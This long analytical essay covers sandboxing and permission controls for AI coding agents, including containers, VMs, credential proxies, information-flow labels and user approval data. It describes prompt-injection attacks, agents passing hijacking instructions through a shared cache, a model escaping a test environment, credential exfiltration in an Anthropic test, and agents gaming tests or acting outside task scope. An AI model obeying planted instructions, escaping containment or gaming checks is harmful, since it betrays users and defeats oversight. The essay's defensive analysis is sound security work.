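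Developers usually assess a sandbox by what one agent can do from inside it. In his autumn 2026 essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks what happens when many sandboxed agents use the same services. He describes agents in separate sandboxes that found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software (quoted in Willison, 1 October 2026). The instructions changed the behavior of the agents that read them.

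Green sees in this the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. In his view, a worm would have everything it needs if email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package cache and people's personal agents replaced the sandboxed ones.

One could respond that these sandboxes were badly built. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had said something similar in July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. He thought the incident surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". That may be a fair criticism of one company, and better sandboxes might fix the package cache problem, but they wouldn't answer Green's larger point, because people connect agents to email so that the agents can exchange messages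 with others.

In Lampson's terms, the package cache is a storage channel, and he considered storage channels fairly straightforward to block once identified. But he was worried about data getting out. Because a language model doesn't firmly separate data from instructions, any channel that carries text to an agent can also carry commands. One agent might steer another that has access it lacks, even though both stay within their own permissions.

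A better reply to Green is that sandboxes don't have to be perfect to stop a worm. Like an infectious disease, a worm dies out if each hijacked agent hijacks fewer than one other on average. Suppose 20 agents read what a hijacked agent writes, and 10% of them obey it and pass it on. Each hijacked agent then hijacks two more, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If only four agents read each message, the average falls to 0.4, and the average outbreak reaches fewer than two agents, including the first.

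Owners can lower this number without making any model immune. *17,600 Actions*, a post by Docker, which sells container software, recommends controlling where agents can store lasting data and separating permission to read from permission to write. An agent that can only read a shared cache may still be hijacked through it, but can't spread the infection that way. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, adds that when one agent delegates work to another, the authority it passes on should narrow at each step. A hijacked agent then couldn't gain powers by asking a better-connected agent for help. CoSAI also distinguishes permission to reach a service from permission to take particular actions there. In its example, a gym agent's permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

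The calculation assumes that 10% of readers obey, but an attacker may get a much larger share to do so. Many agents run on the same model, so a text that hijacks one will probably hijack others, and the attacker can test it privately before sending it. If nearly every reader obeys, the outbreak dies out only if each hijacked agent reaches fewer than one other on average. That limit is feasible for a package cache, which most agents only need to read. It is much harder to meet for an agent that answers email from strangers, or for a coding agent that reads public bug reports and posts replies where other people's agents will read them.

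## The argument that ordinary engineering makes agents materially safer

Engineers who build sandboxes mostly accept that no boundary is complete. They argue that the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, and that people can restrict that access one piece at a time. A well-placed boundary should also reduce how often the agent needs approval, because most of its work happens where it can do little damage.

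A test at Anthropic shows why restrictions shouldn't be left to the model. In February 2026, a researcher there tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. In 25 runs, Claude sent cloud credentials from the machine to an outside address 24 times. The model's safeguards look for departures from what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. A rule against either reading the credentials file or connecting to unknown addresses would have prevented the theft.

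If each of those rules failed independently one time in ten, a theft would succeed only one time in a hundred. In practice the rules depend on each other, so the benefit is smaller. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a hijacked agent with no limits on files could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access, so a sandbox needs limits on both files and network access.

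An agent needs only write access to destroy files, and network rules don't restrict that access. Where the agent must have write access, builders try to make the damage smaller or easier to undo. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder in a mode that allows editing but not deletion. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey by Rashidi (2026), covers DeltaBox, a research system that can save or restore an agent's working state in under ten milliseconds. Neither DeltaBox nor Cowork's no-deletion mode can recall an email the agent has sent.

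### One command inside a sandbox

In the earlier example, the developer asked an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. Suppose the agent now runs the tests in a sandbox, and they need a library that isn't on the machine.

Before a command starts, the harness (the program around the model) writes a policy listing what the command may read, write and connect to. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the code editor Cursor builds this policy from the project's settings, the employer's settings and a list of files the user wants Cursor to ignore.

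The harness then has the operating system start the command with reduced rights. On a Mac, Cursor uses Seatbelt, a system feature from 2007 that applies a policy to a command. On Linux, it uses two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock restricts access to files, and seccomp blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

The limits also cover the test runner and everything it starts, while a harness that only inspects commands can't provide that coverage. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command has started another program, the harness can't monitor or control that program. Zed, another code editor, already let users write rules about individual commands, but its developers added a sandbox because an agent can get the same result with a different command. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709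 lists of forbidden commands from public projects, which found that 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

When the tests try to download the missing library, the operating system refuses the connection and the command fails. The model then has to infer why. In Cursor's early tests, agents often kept rerunning the same command. Cursor changed the error report to include the rule responsible and sometimes a suggestion to ask for more access. Haugland reports that agents then recovered much better, but gives no figures.

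The agent can now look for another way, such as a copy of the library already on the disk, or it can ask for wider access. Zed shows the user what access the agent is requesting and the reason the agent gives. However, NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to change their own configuration files, even with approval, because those files can start programs outside the sandbox.

All of this depends on the operating system enforcing the policy. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first version that blocked the network through settings that ordinary programs follow. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" because a program that ignored the settings could still connect. Windows Firewall could enforce the block, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's because both ran under the same Windows account. OpenAI therefore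 created separate accounts for the agent's commands and blocked all outgoing traffic from one of them, but someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox restricts a command but leaves it on the user's system. A container gives the command its own set of files and list of running programs but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones. Small virtual machines that start quickly are often called microVMs.

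| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What it keeps separate | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed tools and the user's real files | Only the permissions | A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the policy exposes the machine |
| Container | Kernel and any folders the user opens to it | Files and running programs | Someone must rebuild the developer's setup inside it |
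| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and any folders the user opens to it | Kernel, files and running programs | Slower to start, uses more memory, harder to monitor |

Containers share the host's kernel, so they are exposed to its flaws. Container software can have flaws too. In one case from Rashidi's survey, a flaw in runc, a program that runs many containers, let a malicious container reach the host's files until the flaw was repaired. NVIDIA recommends virtualization for this reason. An agent that takes complete control of the system inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

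Cursor and OpenAI both chose operating-system sandboxes for developers' own machines. On a Mac, containers would have restricted Cursor to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on home editions of Windows.

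Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because office workers are less likely than programmers to know whether a command is safe. But employers' security software on the computer couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Employers can retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

One boundary can interfere with another. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's built-in sandbox may need system features that a container doesn't provide, and may then switch to weaker protection without notice.

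The case for virtual machines is persuasive but rests mostly on reasoning about what they share. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test competing designs on the same benchmark. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the choice of boundary may matter less than the code around it. Its hypervisors and other standard components held up, but the parts it wrote itself had flaws.

### The trade-offs in Codex

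OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains three default rules. Each gives up some ability, some protection or both.

Codex may write inside the workspace, usually the project folder, so it can edit source code without asking each time. It can't change git's own data or the Codex configuration there. Git has to write to its own data to save a commit, so committing needs extra permission. The rule doesn't protect anything else in the workspace. OpenAI gives the example of an agent altering an installed code formatter. If the developer's editor runs that formatter whenever it saves a file, the altered code runs with the developer's permissions.

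Codex may also read most files that the user can read. Compilers and build tools rely on libraries and settings scattered across the machine, and OpenAI says that limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. But this access means that files containing passwords or keys may be readable too. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't list this among its mandatory controls, which suggests that its security team also sees the difficulty. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a compromise in which the user marks particular files as unreadable, though this protects only the secrets the user remembers to list.

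The third rule turns off network access for commands, which prevents them from uploading anything they have read or downloading a missing library. What they read can still leave the machine, because the model runs in the cloud and Codex has to send it the output of each command. If a command prints a password, for example, OpenAI's servers receive it. Most developers would worry much less about this than about a thief receiving the password, but a company with strict rules about its data may disagree.

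The network rule makes the broad reading rule much easier to justify. If a developer opens the network completely to install one library, every secret the agent can read could be sent off the machine. The developer could instead allow only the addresses the task needs. OpenAI does roughly this when its own staff use Codex. It allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

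Like any sandbox, these rules can't detect whether the user wanted a change. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless actions outside the scope of their task at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed this problem.

### Keeping real keys outside the sandbox

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without ever holding it. A proxy is a program that passes on network requests, and this one adds the key on the way. Willison describes how a service called Deno Sandbox does it:

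1. The owner gives the service a key and lists the addresses that may receive it.
2. Inside the sandbox, a meaningless placeholder stands in for the key.
3. The agent's code sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the address and replaces the placeholder with the real key.

A hijacked agent can leak only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. Suppose a key stays valid for 90 days and the agent's session lasts an hour. Someone who steals the key can use it from any computer for up to 2,160 hours, while a hijacked agent behind the proxy can use it for at most one hour.

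Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares a credential proxy with two alternatives. Putting an ordinary key in the sandbox is the simplest method and the least secure. The other alternative is to give the agent an identity token that it exchanges for a very short-lived key. That limits the damage from a leak, but many services don't support it. Cloudflare sells a credential proxy, so it has an interest in the comparison, though its points about the alternatives seem fair.

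However, a hijacked agent doesn't need to steal a GitHub token if the proxy will attach the token to a harmful request. A good proxy therefore checks the request as well as the address. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's proxy can confirm that the agent is pushing to the branch set for the task before adding the real token. The agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't use the token to overwrite other branches.

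Checking only the address can fail badly. An outside party showed Anthropic that a user's files could leave Claude Cowork through an address on its allowlist and end up in an attacker's account. Anthropic now thinks of each address on an allowlist as permission to use everything the service at that address can do. One large service may offer hundreds of functions, so even a short allowlist can be considerably less safe than it looks.

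### Running the agent outside the sandbox

Developers can also keep the agent's own login keys out of the sandbox by running the agent outside it and sending in only the agent's commands. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this an external sandbox and describes three prototypes that work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. This arrangement also prevents the agent's commands from altering the agent itself, and Willison thinks it makes the boundary easier to check.

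Anthropic moved the agent in Claude Cowork outside the virtual machine because users had no working agent when the virtual machine failed to start. With the agent outside, Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the code that Claude runs.

OpenAI has made a similar separation in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for companies that build their own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), this keeps credentials away from the code the model writes. If a container fails, the agent can continue in a new one from its last saved point.

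The drawback is that a program running outside the sandbox may be able to run commands outside it too. Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude Code, where such a program determines which commands to sandbox. A malicious instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. The original Claude Cowork had no such program, so nothing could exempt a command from the sandbox.

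How much a sandbox helps depends on which of the agent's tools go through it. Willison's instructions for Pi switch off its built-in tools, so it has to go through the sandbox to work with files and run commands. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages, but not the tool that edits files. A buyer who asks only whether a product has a sandbox could miss this difference.

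### What the figures on interruptions measure

Two companies have published figures for how much sandboxes reduce interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. In February 2026, Haugland reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Neither company published its method. Anthropic didn't say how many people or sessions it counted, over what period, or whether people did the same kind of work before and after. Its staff may be unusually good at setting up Claude Code. Haugland doesn't explain how Cursor chose the sessions it compared. If many people in the unsandboxed group approved everything automatically, their agents would rarely have stopped, and the true benefit for everyone else would be greater than 40%. If people used the sandbox mainly for simple tasks, the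 true benefit would be smaller.

The two figures also don't support a ranking of the products, because Anthropic counted permission prompts while Cursor counted stops, and the two agents probably asked for approval at different rates to begin with.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. They call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on the work and the settings. At the same rate, a task with 500 actions would still stop 36 times, which helps explain why OpenAI added an automatic reviewer.

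Sandboxes very likely reduce interruptions, because the mechanism is simple and three companies report reductions. But none of these numbers measures harm. Bypass mode also removes nearly all permission prompts, and it doesn't make agents safer. The sandbox figures matter for safety only if the sandbox prevents damage that careful approvals would have caught, if users review the remaining requests more carefully, or if fewer interruptions keep users from switching to full access, which Trębacz and colleagues argue frustrated users do.

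A hijacked agent in a sandbox can still damage the project it has permission to edit, so Anthropic overstated its evidence when it announced that a sandbox ensures that even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated". In its more careful May 2026 account, the company presents containment as one of several layers of protection.

### The web browser as a precedent

The web browser is the best-known success of this kind of engineering. Browsers run code written by strangers on almost every page, and Chrome has run that code in restricted processes since its release in 2008. An attacker who takes over one of these processes usually needs a second flaw, in the sandbox or the operating system, to reach the user's files. Attackers have repeatedly found such flaws, and browser makers have fixed them and kept the design. Billions of people now open unfamiliar websites without approving each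 script.

This is good evidence that an incomplete boundary can be useful and that people will sometimes accept one. There is also a direct technical link, since Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome uses Seatbelt too.

The comparison is weaker on access because a coding agent, unlike a web page, usually can't do its job without reading the user's documents or starting other programs. OpenAI considered AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for apps whose exact access needs are known in advance. Wiesen found it too narrow for an agent that uses shells, package managers and whatever other programs the task requires. Haugland similarly complains that most existing Windows sandboxing features suit browsers, not general developer tools.

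Web developers also write their pages to work within the browser's limits, while most developer tools are written as if they can use the whole machine. This difference may shrink. Haugland hopes to see agents trained on the limits of their sandbox. Such agents might plan around those limits from the start.

Browser sandboxes also do little to stop a user from typing a password into a fake website, because the page doesn't have to escape the sandbox to receive it. Prompt injection is similar when it tricks an agent into misusing access that the user has given it. Phishing remains common after many years of work on browser security, so browsers are a discouraging precedent here.

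### The cost of configuring new abilities

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that each new ability needs new configuration. An agent that at first only edits files may later need access to a package registry, a test database and a cloud account. Some requirements, such as the spending limit zmmmmm mentioned, can't be expressed as rules about files and connections.

NVIDIA responds with four levels of rules. The first blocks access to critical files outside the workspace, and users can't override it. The second lets the agent read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files. The third is a short list of specific exceptions, such as permission to read one particular key. The fourth requires case-by-case approval for everything else. Most tasks should need no new rules because they fall within the first two levels. OpenAI offers similar tools for Codex,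 including settings for extra folders the agent may write to and reusable, named sets of permissions.

The objection is less serious because teams can reuse permissions. A team that allows its package registry once doesn't have to do so again for each task, so the effort depends mainly on how many kinds of access the team needs, and less on how much work its agents do. The team can set a spending limit in the cloud account itself or in a proxy that checks each request.

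But reuse can conflict with safety. NVIDIA says the user should approve every instance of an action the sandbox forbids, such as opening a network connection, and that approving once and allowing repeats is not an adequate control. For a developer whose agent needs many such exceptions, this could bring back the approval fatigue that the sandbox was meant to reduce. NVIDIA recommends narrow allowlists, which would help, but someone has to write them correctly.

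There is little research on how well people configure sandboxes. Rashidi found that no enforcement mechanism in the survey addresses mistakes in writing the policy. One paper examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that products often gave users only two options, unrestricted access to files or constant requests for approval. This is a fixable fault in the products, but it means that many people have never tried a well-configured sandbox.

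Developers also notice rules that are too strict sooner than rules that are too loose. An overly strict rule stops the agent, so the developer fixes it within minutes, but nobody has a reason to look at a loose one until something goes wrong. Unless somebody regularly removes access that agents no longer use, the rules will tend to loosen over time.

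## The argument for permissions that shrink when the agent reads untrusted content

In an example zmmmmm gave when proposing the shrinking sandbox on Hacker News, an agent that has read only trusted material might control $1,000 in a cloud account. Once it reads something untrusted, it becomes "tainted" and its balance drops to $50.

Most of the sandboxes described so far keep the same limits throughout a session, so their designers have to set those limits for its riskiest moment. OpenAI's default block on network access for Codex's commands, for example, also stops a command that has read nothing sensitive and only needs to download a library. If the limit depended on what the agent had read, the connection could stay open until the agent read something that made network access risky.

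Whether zmmmmm's rule beats a fixed spending limit depends on how much work the agent can do before it reads untrusted text. Suppose a team runs 100 sessions a month, and 30 of them need to spend more than $50. A fixed $50 limit blocks all 30, while a $1,000 limit lets them run but means a planted instruction in any session could make the agent waste up to $1,000. If 20 of the 30 read nothing untrusted, the rule lets them run and still limits any agent that has read untrusted text to $50. If all 30 start with a stranger's bug report, the rule does no better than the fixed $50 limit.

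### Labels that travel with the data

Computer scientists call the general method information-flow control, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything made from that data inherits the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

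Each label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have tampered with it, and lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

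Before the agent acts, a program outside the model checks the action against the labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first, which could be called the trust rule, lets the agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second, the reader rule, lets the agent send data only to destinations where everyone with access is allowed to read that data.

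Suppose a developer asks an agent to deal with a bug report on a public project. The agent reads the report, then a private configuration file, and then tries to post a public comment. The table shows the label on the agent's conversation after each step and whether each rule would then let it post.

| Latest step | Trust | Who may read | Trust rule | Reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes the request | Trusted | Everyone | May post | May post |
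| Agent reads the bug report | Untrusted | Everyone | May not post | May post |
| Agent reads the private file | Untrusted | The team | May not post | May not post |

By the time the agent tries to comment, both rules forbid it. The check doesn't have to detect a planted instruction in the bug report or a password in the comment, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

The reader rule alone would stop a hijacked agent from publishing the private file, but not from deleting a branch. An agent under only the trust rule could publish the private file if it had read nothing from outsiders. Costa and colleagues aren't very worried about this, since a disclosure that no outsider influenced was presumably intentional. That assumption seems too optimistic, because an agent in Anthropic's log uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster while trying to be helpful.

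The owner can also relax a rule for actions that do little harm. A silly public comment is easy to delete, so the owner might exempt comments from the trust rule. The agent could then answer the bug report as long as it had not read anything private.

### Planning without reading

In this simple version the label applies to the whole conversation, so one untrusted sentence taints everything that follows. One way to avoid this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarizes a two-model design for this that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools.

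CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, uses a similar idea and has the planning model write code. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the newest bug report and send the summary to a colleague. The plan has three steps: fetch the report, have the quarantined model summarize it, and send the summary. Text planted in the report can spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth step or change the recipient. The protection relies on the user's request being trustworthy and on the planner being able to choose the steps without seeing the untrusted data. In the March discussion, another commenter mentioned a simpler, related approach for coding agents, in which the agent writes its own security policy before it opens any untrusted file.

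FIDES hides less, putting a placeholder in the conversation only where the real data would worsen the conversation's label. The planner can pass that placeholder to other tools. If it needs information about the hidden data, it can send an isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or a no. The owner may therefore still let an agent that has seen only this answer create a calendar event.

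Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can stop private data from flowing directly to people who may not read it. The proof doesn't cover what somebody could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent opens a public web page only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who can see visits to the page learns whether the file contains that word. This leak resembles Lampson's covert channels. Preventing such leaks would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after a private read, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

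The guarantee also depends on correct labels. FIDES can use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though one of them may have forwarded it. These labels don't prevent an agent that has read only trusted data from misunderstanding the user and deleting the wrong thing.

### The price in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They measured how many tasks an agent completed when nobody attacked it, and separately how many planted instructions succeeded. These results are for GPT-4o, and the averages weight the four environments equally.

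| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% | 0 |

In the simple version, an ordinary agent with rules, one untrusted sentence taints the whole conversation. This agent completes half as many tasks as before, and barely a fifth on Slack. Hiding data recovers eight points on average. It worsens results on the travel tasks, where there was little to gain because the rules already let tainted agents use most of the tools.

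FIDES still completes only 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. About 24 of those 34 percentage points aren't due to refusals, because FIDES loses them even with its rules switched off. GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden data, and in one task it tainted itself by fetching a list of Slack channels it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the loss with the rules off was only 6.3 points, and current models would probably do better. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss "modest", which fits the 6.3-point figure but not the 34-point one.

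A better model can't help much with tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data. These made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. An agent that completed every other task and none of these would average about 75% across the four categories. Questions with fixed answers might make some of these tasks possible, but the experiment didn't include them.

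Costa and colleagues obtained the zero in the last column knowing in advance where the attacks would come from, because they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real owner has to guess which fields an attacker will use. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. The researchers inspected such cases and did not count them, for instance because the rules permitted the message in question. So the zero means that no attack broke the rules, but an attacker could still have altered some text.

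When attackers were active, the unprotected agent still completed about 72% of its users' tasks on average, compared with 50% for FIDES. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would prefer the unprotected agent, even when it was also following the attacker's instructions.

FIDES also makes extra calls to the model, which take time and money. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods of this kind slow agents down substantially. Trusting the model to resist injection would be faster and cheaper, but *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

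### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can apply much of this reasoning without tracking any labels. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can be tricked into sending the private data to an attacker. The agent with the bug report had all three by the time it tried to comment, and removing any one would have prevented the theft.

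Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because its last property includes making changes as well as sending messages. A hijacked agent that wipes a production database without sending anything out breaks Meta's rule but doesn't fit the trifecta.

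Meta applies the rule to a coding agent that works on a company's production systems. The agent must be able to access and change those systems, so Meta removes the untrustworthy input. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it, and people review material the filter wrongly blocked. This could work well at a company whose own engineers wrote most of what the agent reads, but it would not suit an open-source maintainer who spends much of the day on reports from strangers.

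The rule also allows permissions to shrink in one way. An agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A developer can do something similar by hand, researching a library in one session and editing private code offline in another. But if the first agent leaves notes for the second, the second also receives any instruction planted in those notes.

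Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also claims that an injection will have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without sensitive access, such as one in a test environment. That is too optimistic for a coding agent, since code written in a test environment may later run somewhere important.

### Rules that depend on past actions

In October 2026 AWS released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. It is a developer preview and so far runs only on Macs with Apple chips. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the operating system confines the agent so that its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic must pass through four checkpoints. Each checkpoint applies rules written in Dogwood, an AWS policy language, and blocks any action that no rule permits.

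All four checkpoints write to one shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Other rules can allow a push to GitHub only after the tests pass, or limit payments to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt fails with an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can tell that it needs to wait.

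These rules are about events, so they are easier to picture than labels but also coarser. Once the agent opens a customer file, the rule in the example blocks every later web request, even those unrelated to the customer. An agent can also satisfy a rule about events without achieving its purpose. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit the tests can make them pass without repairing the code.

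A bigger gap for coding is that when the owner grants the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system enforces the grant, but reads and writes there don't appear in the history. The project folder is the obvious one to grant, and an agent with that access could read an instruction planted in a project file without triggering any rule about untrusted reading. The owner can close the gap by leaving the project folder off the direct-access list and making the agent reach it through the shell and Python checkpoints.

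Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, acknowledges that Strands Box needs more trusted code than a simpler sandbox, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules. The history must also be reliable. InfoQ (2026) says of Dogwood that "the policies mean nothing" without a trustworthy event log. It adds that the log holds sensitive data, so companies have to decide how long to keep it.

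### Who can write the rules

Brooker also concedes that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write. He says leading coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies instructions to help them. This saves effort, but an owner who can't read the policies has to trust a coding agent to write the rules that restrict what agents can do.

AWS has since tried to make the rules easier to check. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview in December, in which a model drafts policies from a company's procedures and logs. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. It also shows which recorded actions a new rule would have blocked. Approved policies can run in Strands Box.

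Rashidi had found no enforcement mechanism that dealt with mistakes in the policy itself, so this is a useful step. Logical checks can show that two rules contradict each other, but not that a consistent set of rules is what the company meant. Replaying old actions won't expose a loose rule if the harmful action it permits has never happened. AWS doesn't seem to expect customers to manage alone. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive telling consulting firms that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice.

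Rules based on trust may take less expertise to write than rules about particular commands. Meta's rule, for example, fits in one sentence. But such a simple rule will refuse more legitimate work, and each exception makes it harder to write.

### When the untrusted text is the task

*Language-Based Agent Control* presents ELBA, a system that lets the model handling outside data use tools, and restricts those tools only after the model has read something untrusted. The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, each paired with five attacks. AgentDojo doesn't test programming, and results like these may not carry over to coding.

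Labels probably spread faster in a coding agent than in the system Costa and colleagues built, where a wrapper around each tool labels its results field by field. A coding agent mostly uses a shell, and a single command that runs the tests may read thousands of files, including libraries by strangers, before printing one block of text. The only safe label for that text is the worst label of anything the command could have read. Codex allows broad read access by default, so an agent repairing auth.ts could be labeled both untrusted and private after its first command.

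Tighter fixed limits would help with this. If the sandbox lets the tests read only the project and libraries the team has checked, the tests' output can keep a more trusted label. Researchers are also trying to make labels spread less. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. An agent could then lose network access after installing a library, before it opens a bug report.

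Shrinking permissions is also difficult because a coding agent often has to follow instructions in untrusted text. The closest examples are AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES refuses to schedule the payment because reading the file has tainted the agent, and Costa and colleagues count these refusals as correct. But "fix the bug in this report" has the same form, and an agent that refused it would be of little use to a developer. CaMeL can't plan the repair in advance when the report determines which files need to change, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't contain enough information to describe a bug.

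This makes zmmmmm's version better suited to coding than a rule that forbids consequential actions, because the tainted agent keeps $50 and can go on working. After reading the report, an agent might lose the right to read the team's secrets, publish a package or push to the main branch, but it could still edit a separate branch and run the tests offline, which is enough to finish many repairs. If nearly every task on a project starts with a stranger's report, though, the owner could set those limits permanently and get almost the same protection from a much simpler system.

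Labels could still help after the session if the branch stayed marked as untrusted, so that no build server or other agent ran it with real credentials until someone had reviewed it. Costa and colleagues allow for upgrading a label after a check, but warn that relying on an unreliable check weakens the guarantee. A reviewer who approves the branch without reading it changes the label to trusted without making the code any safer.

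## Whether users do give up safety for capability

Users can switch off most of the safeguards described so far, or approve everything they flag, so how well these safeguards work depends largely on whether andybak was right about what people choose. Vendors and researchers began publishing evidence on this in 2026, and it is fairly clear about what users do but much less clear about their reasons.

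### What Claude Code users do

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 2% of prompts deserve a refusal, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes still approves 98%. Better models that make fewer bad requests could also explain part of the change since March.

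Users evidently read some of what Claude shows them, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. But someone who rejects a plan may just want a better design, so the figure isn't necessarily evidence of concern for safety.

Users also write rules that stop the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. If these are shares of all users, as they seem to be, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit. Some of them may not have realized this, because a rule that allows Python looks as if it permits only one program.

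Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure combines two different decisions, and a single use is enough to count. By a stricter measure, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The other 75% do not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that users "always" give up safety for capability. Because Anthropic counted sessions, a developer who runs ten a day counts ten times as much as one who runs one a day. The 25% figure also includes an unknown number of sessions inside a container or virtual machine.

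All of this data comes from the vendor, Anthropic, which published it to justify making auto mode the default. The argument for that change is stronger if manual approval works badly. Anthropic didn't explain how it selected the users and sessions it counted, and nobody outside the company can check the figures.

### How habits change with experience

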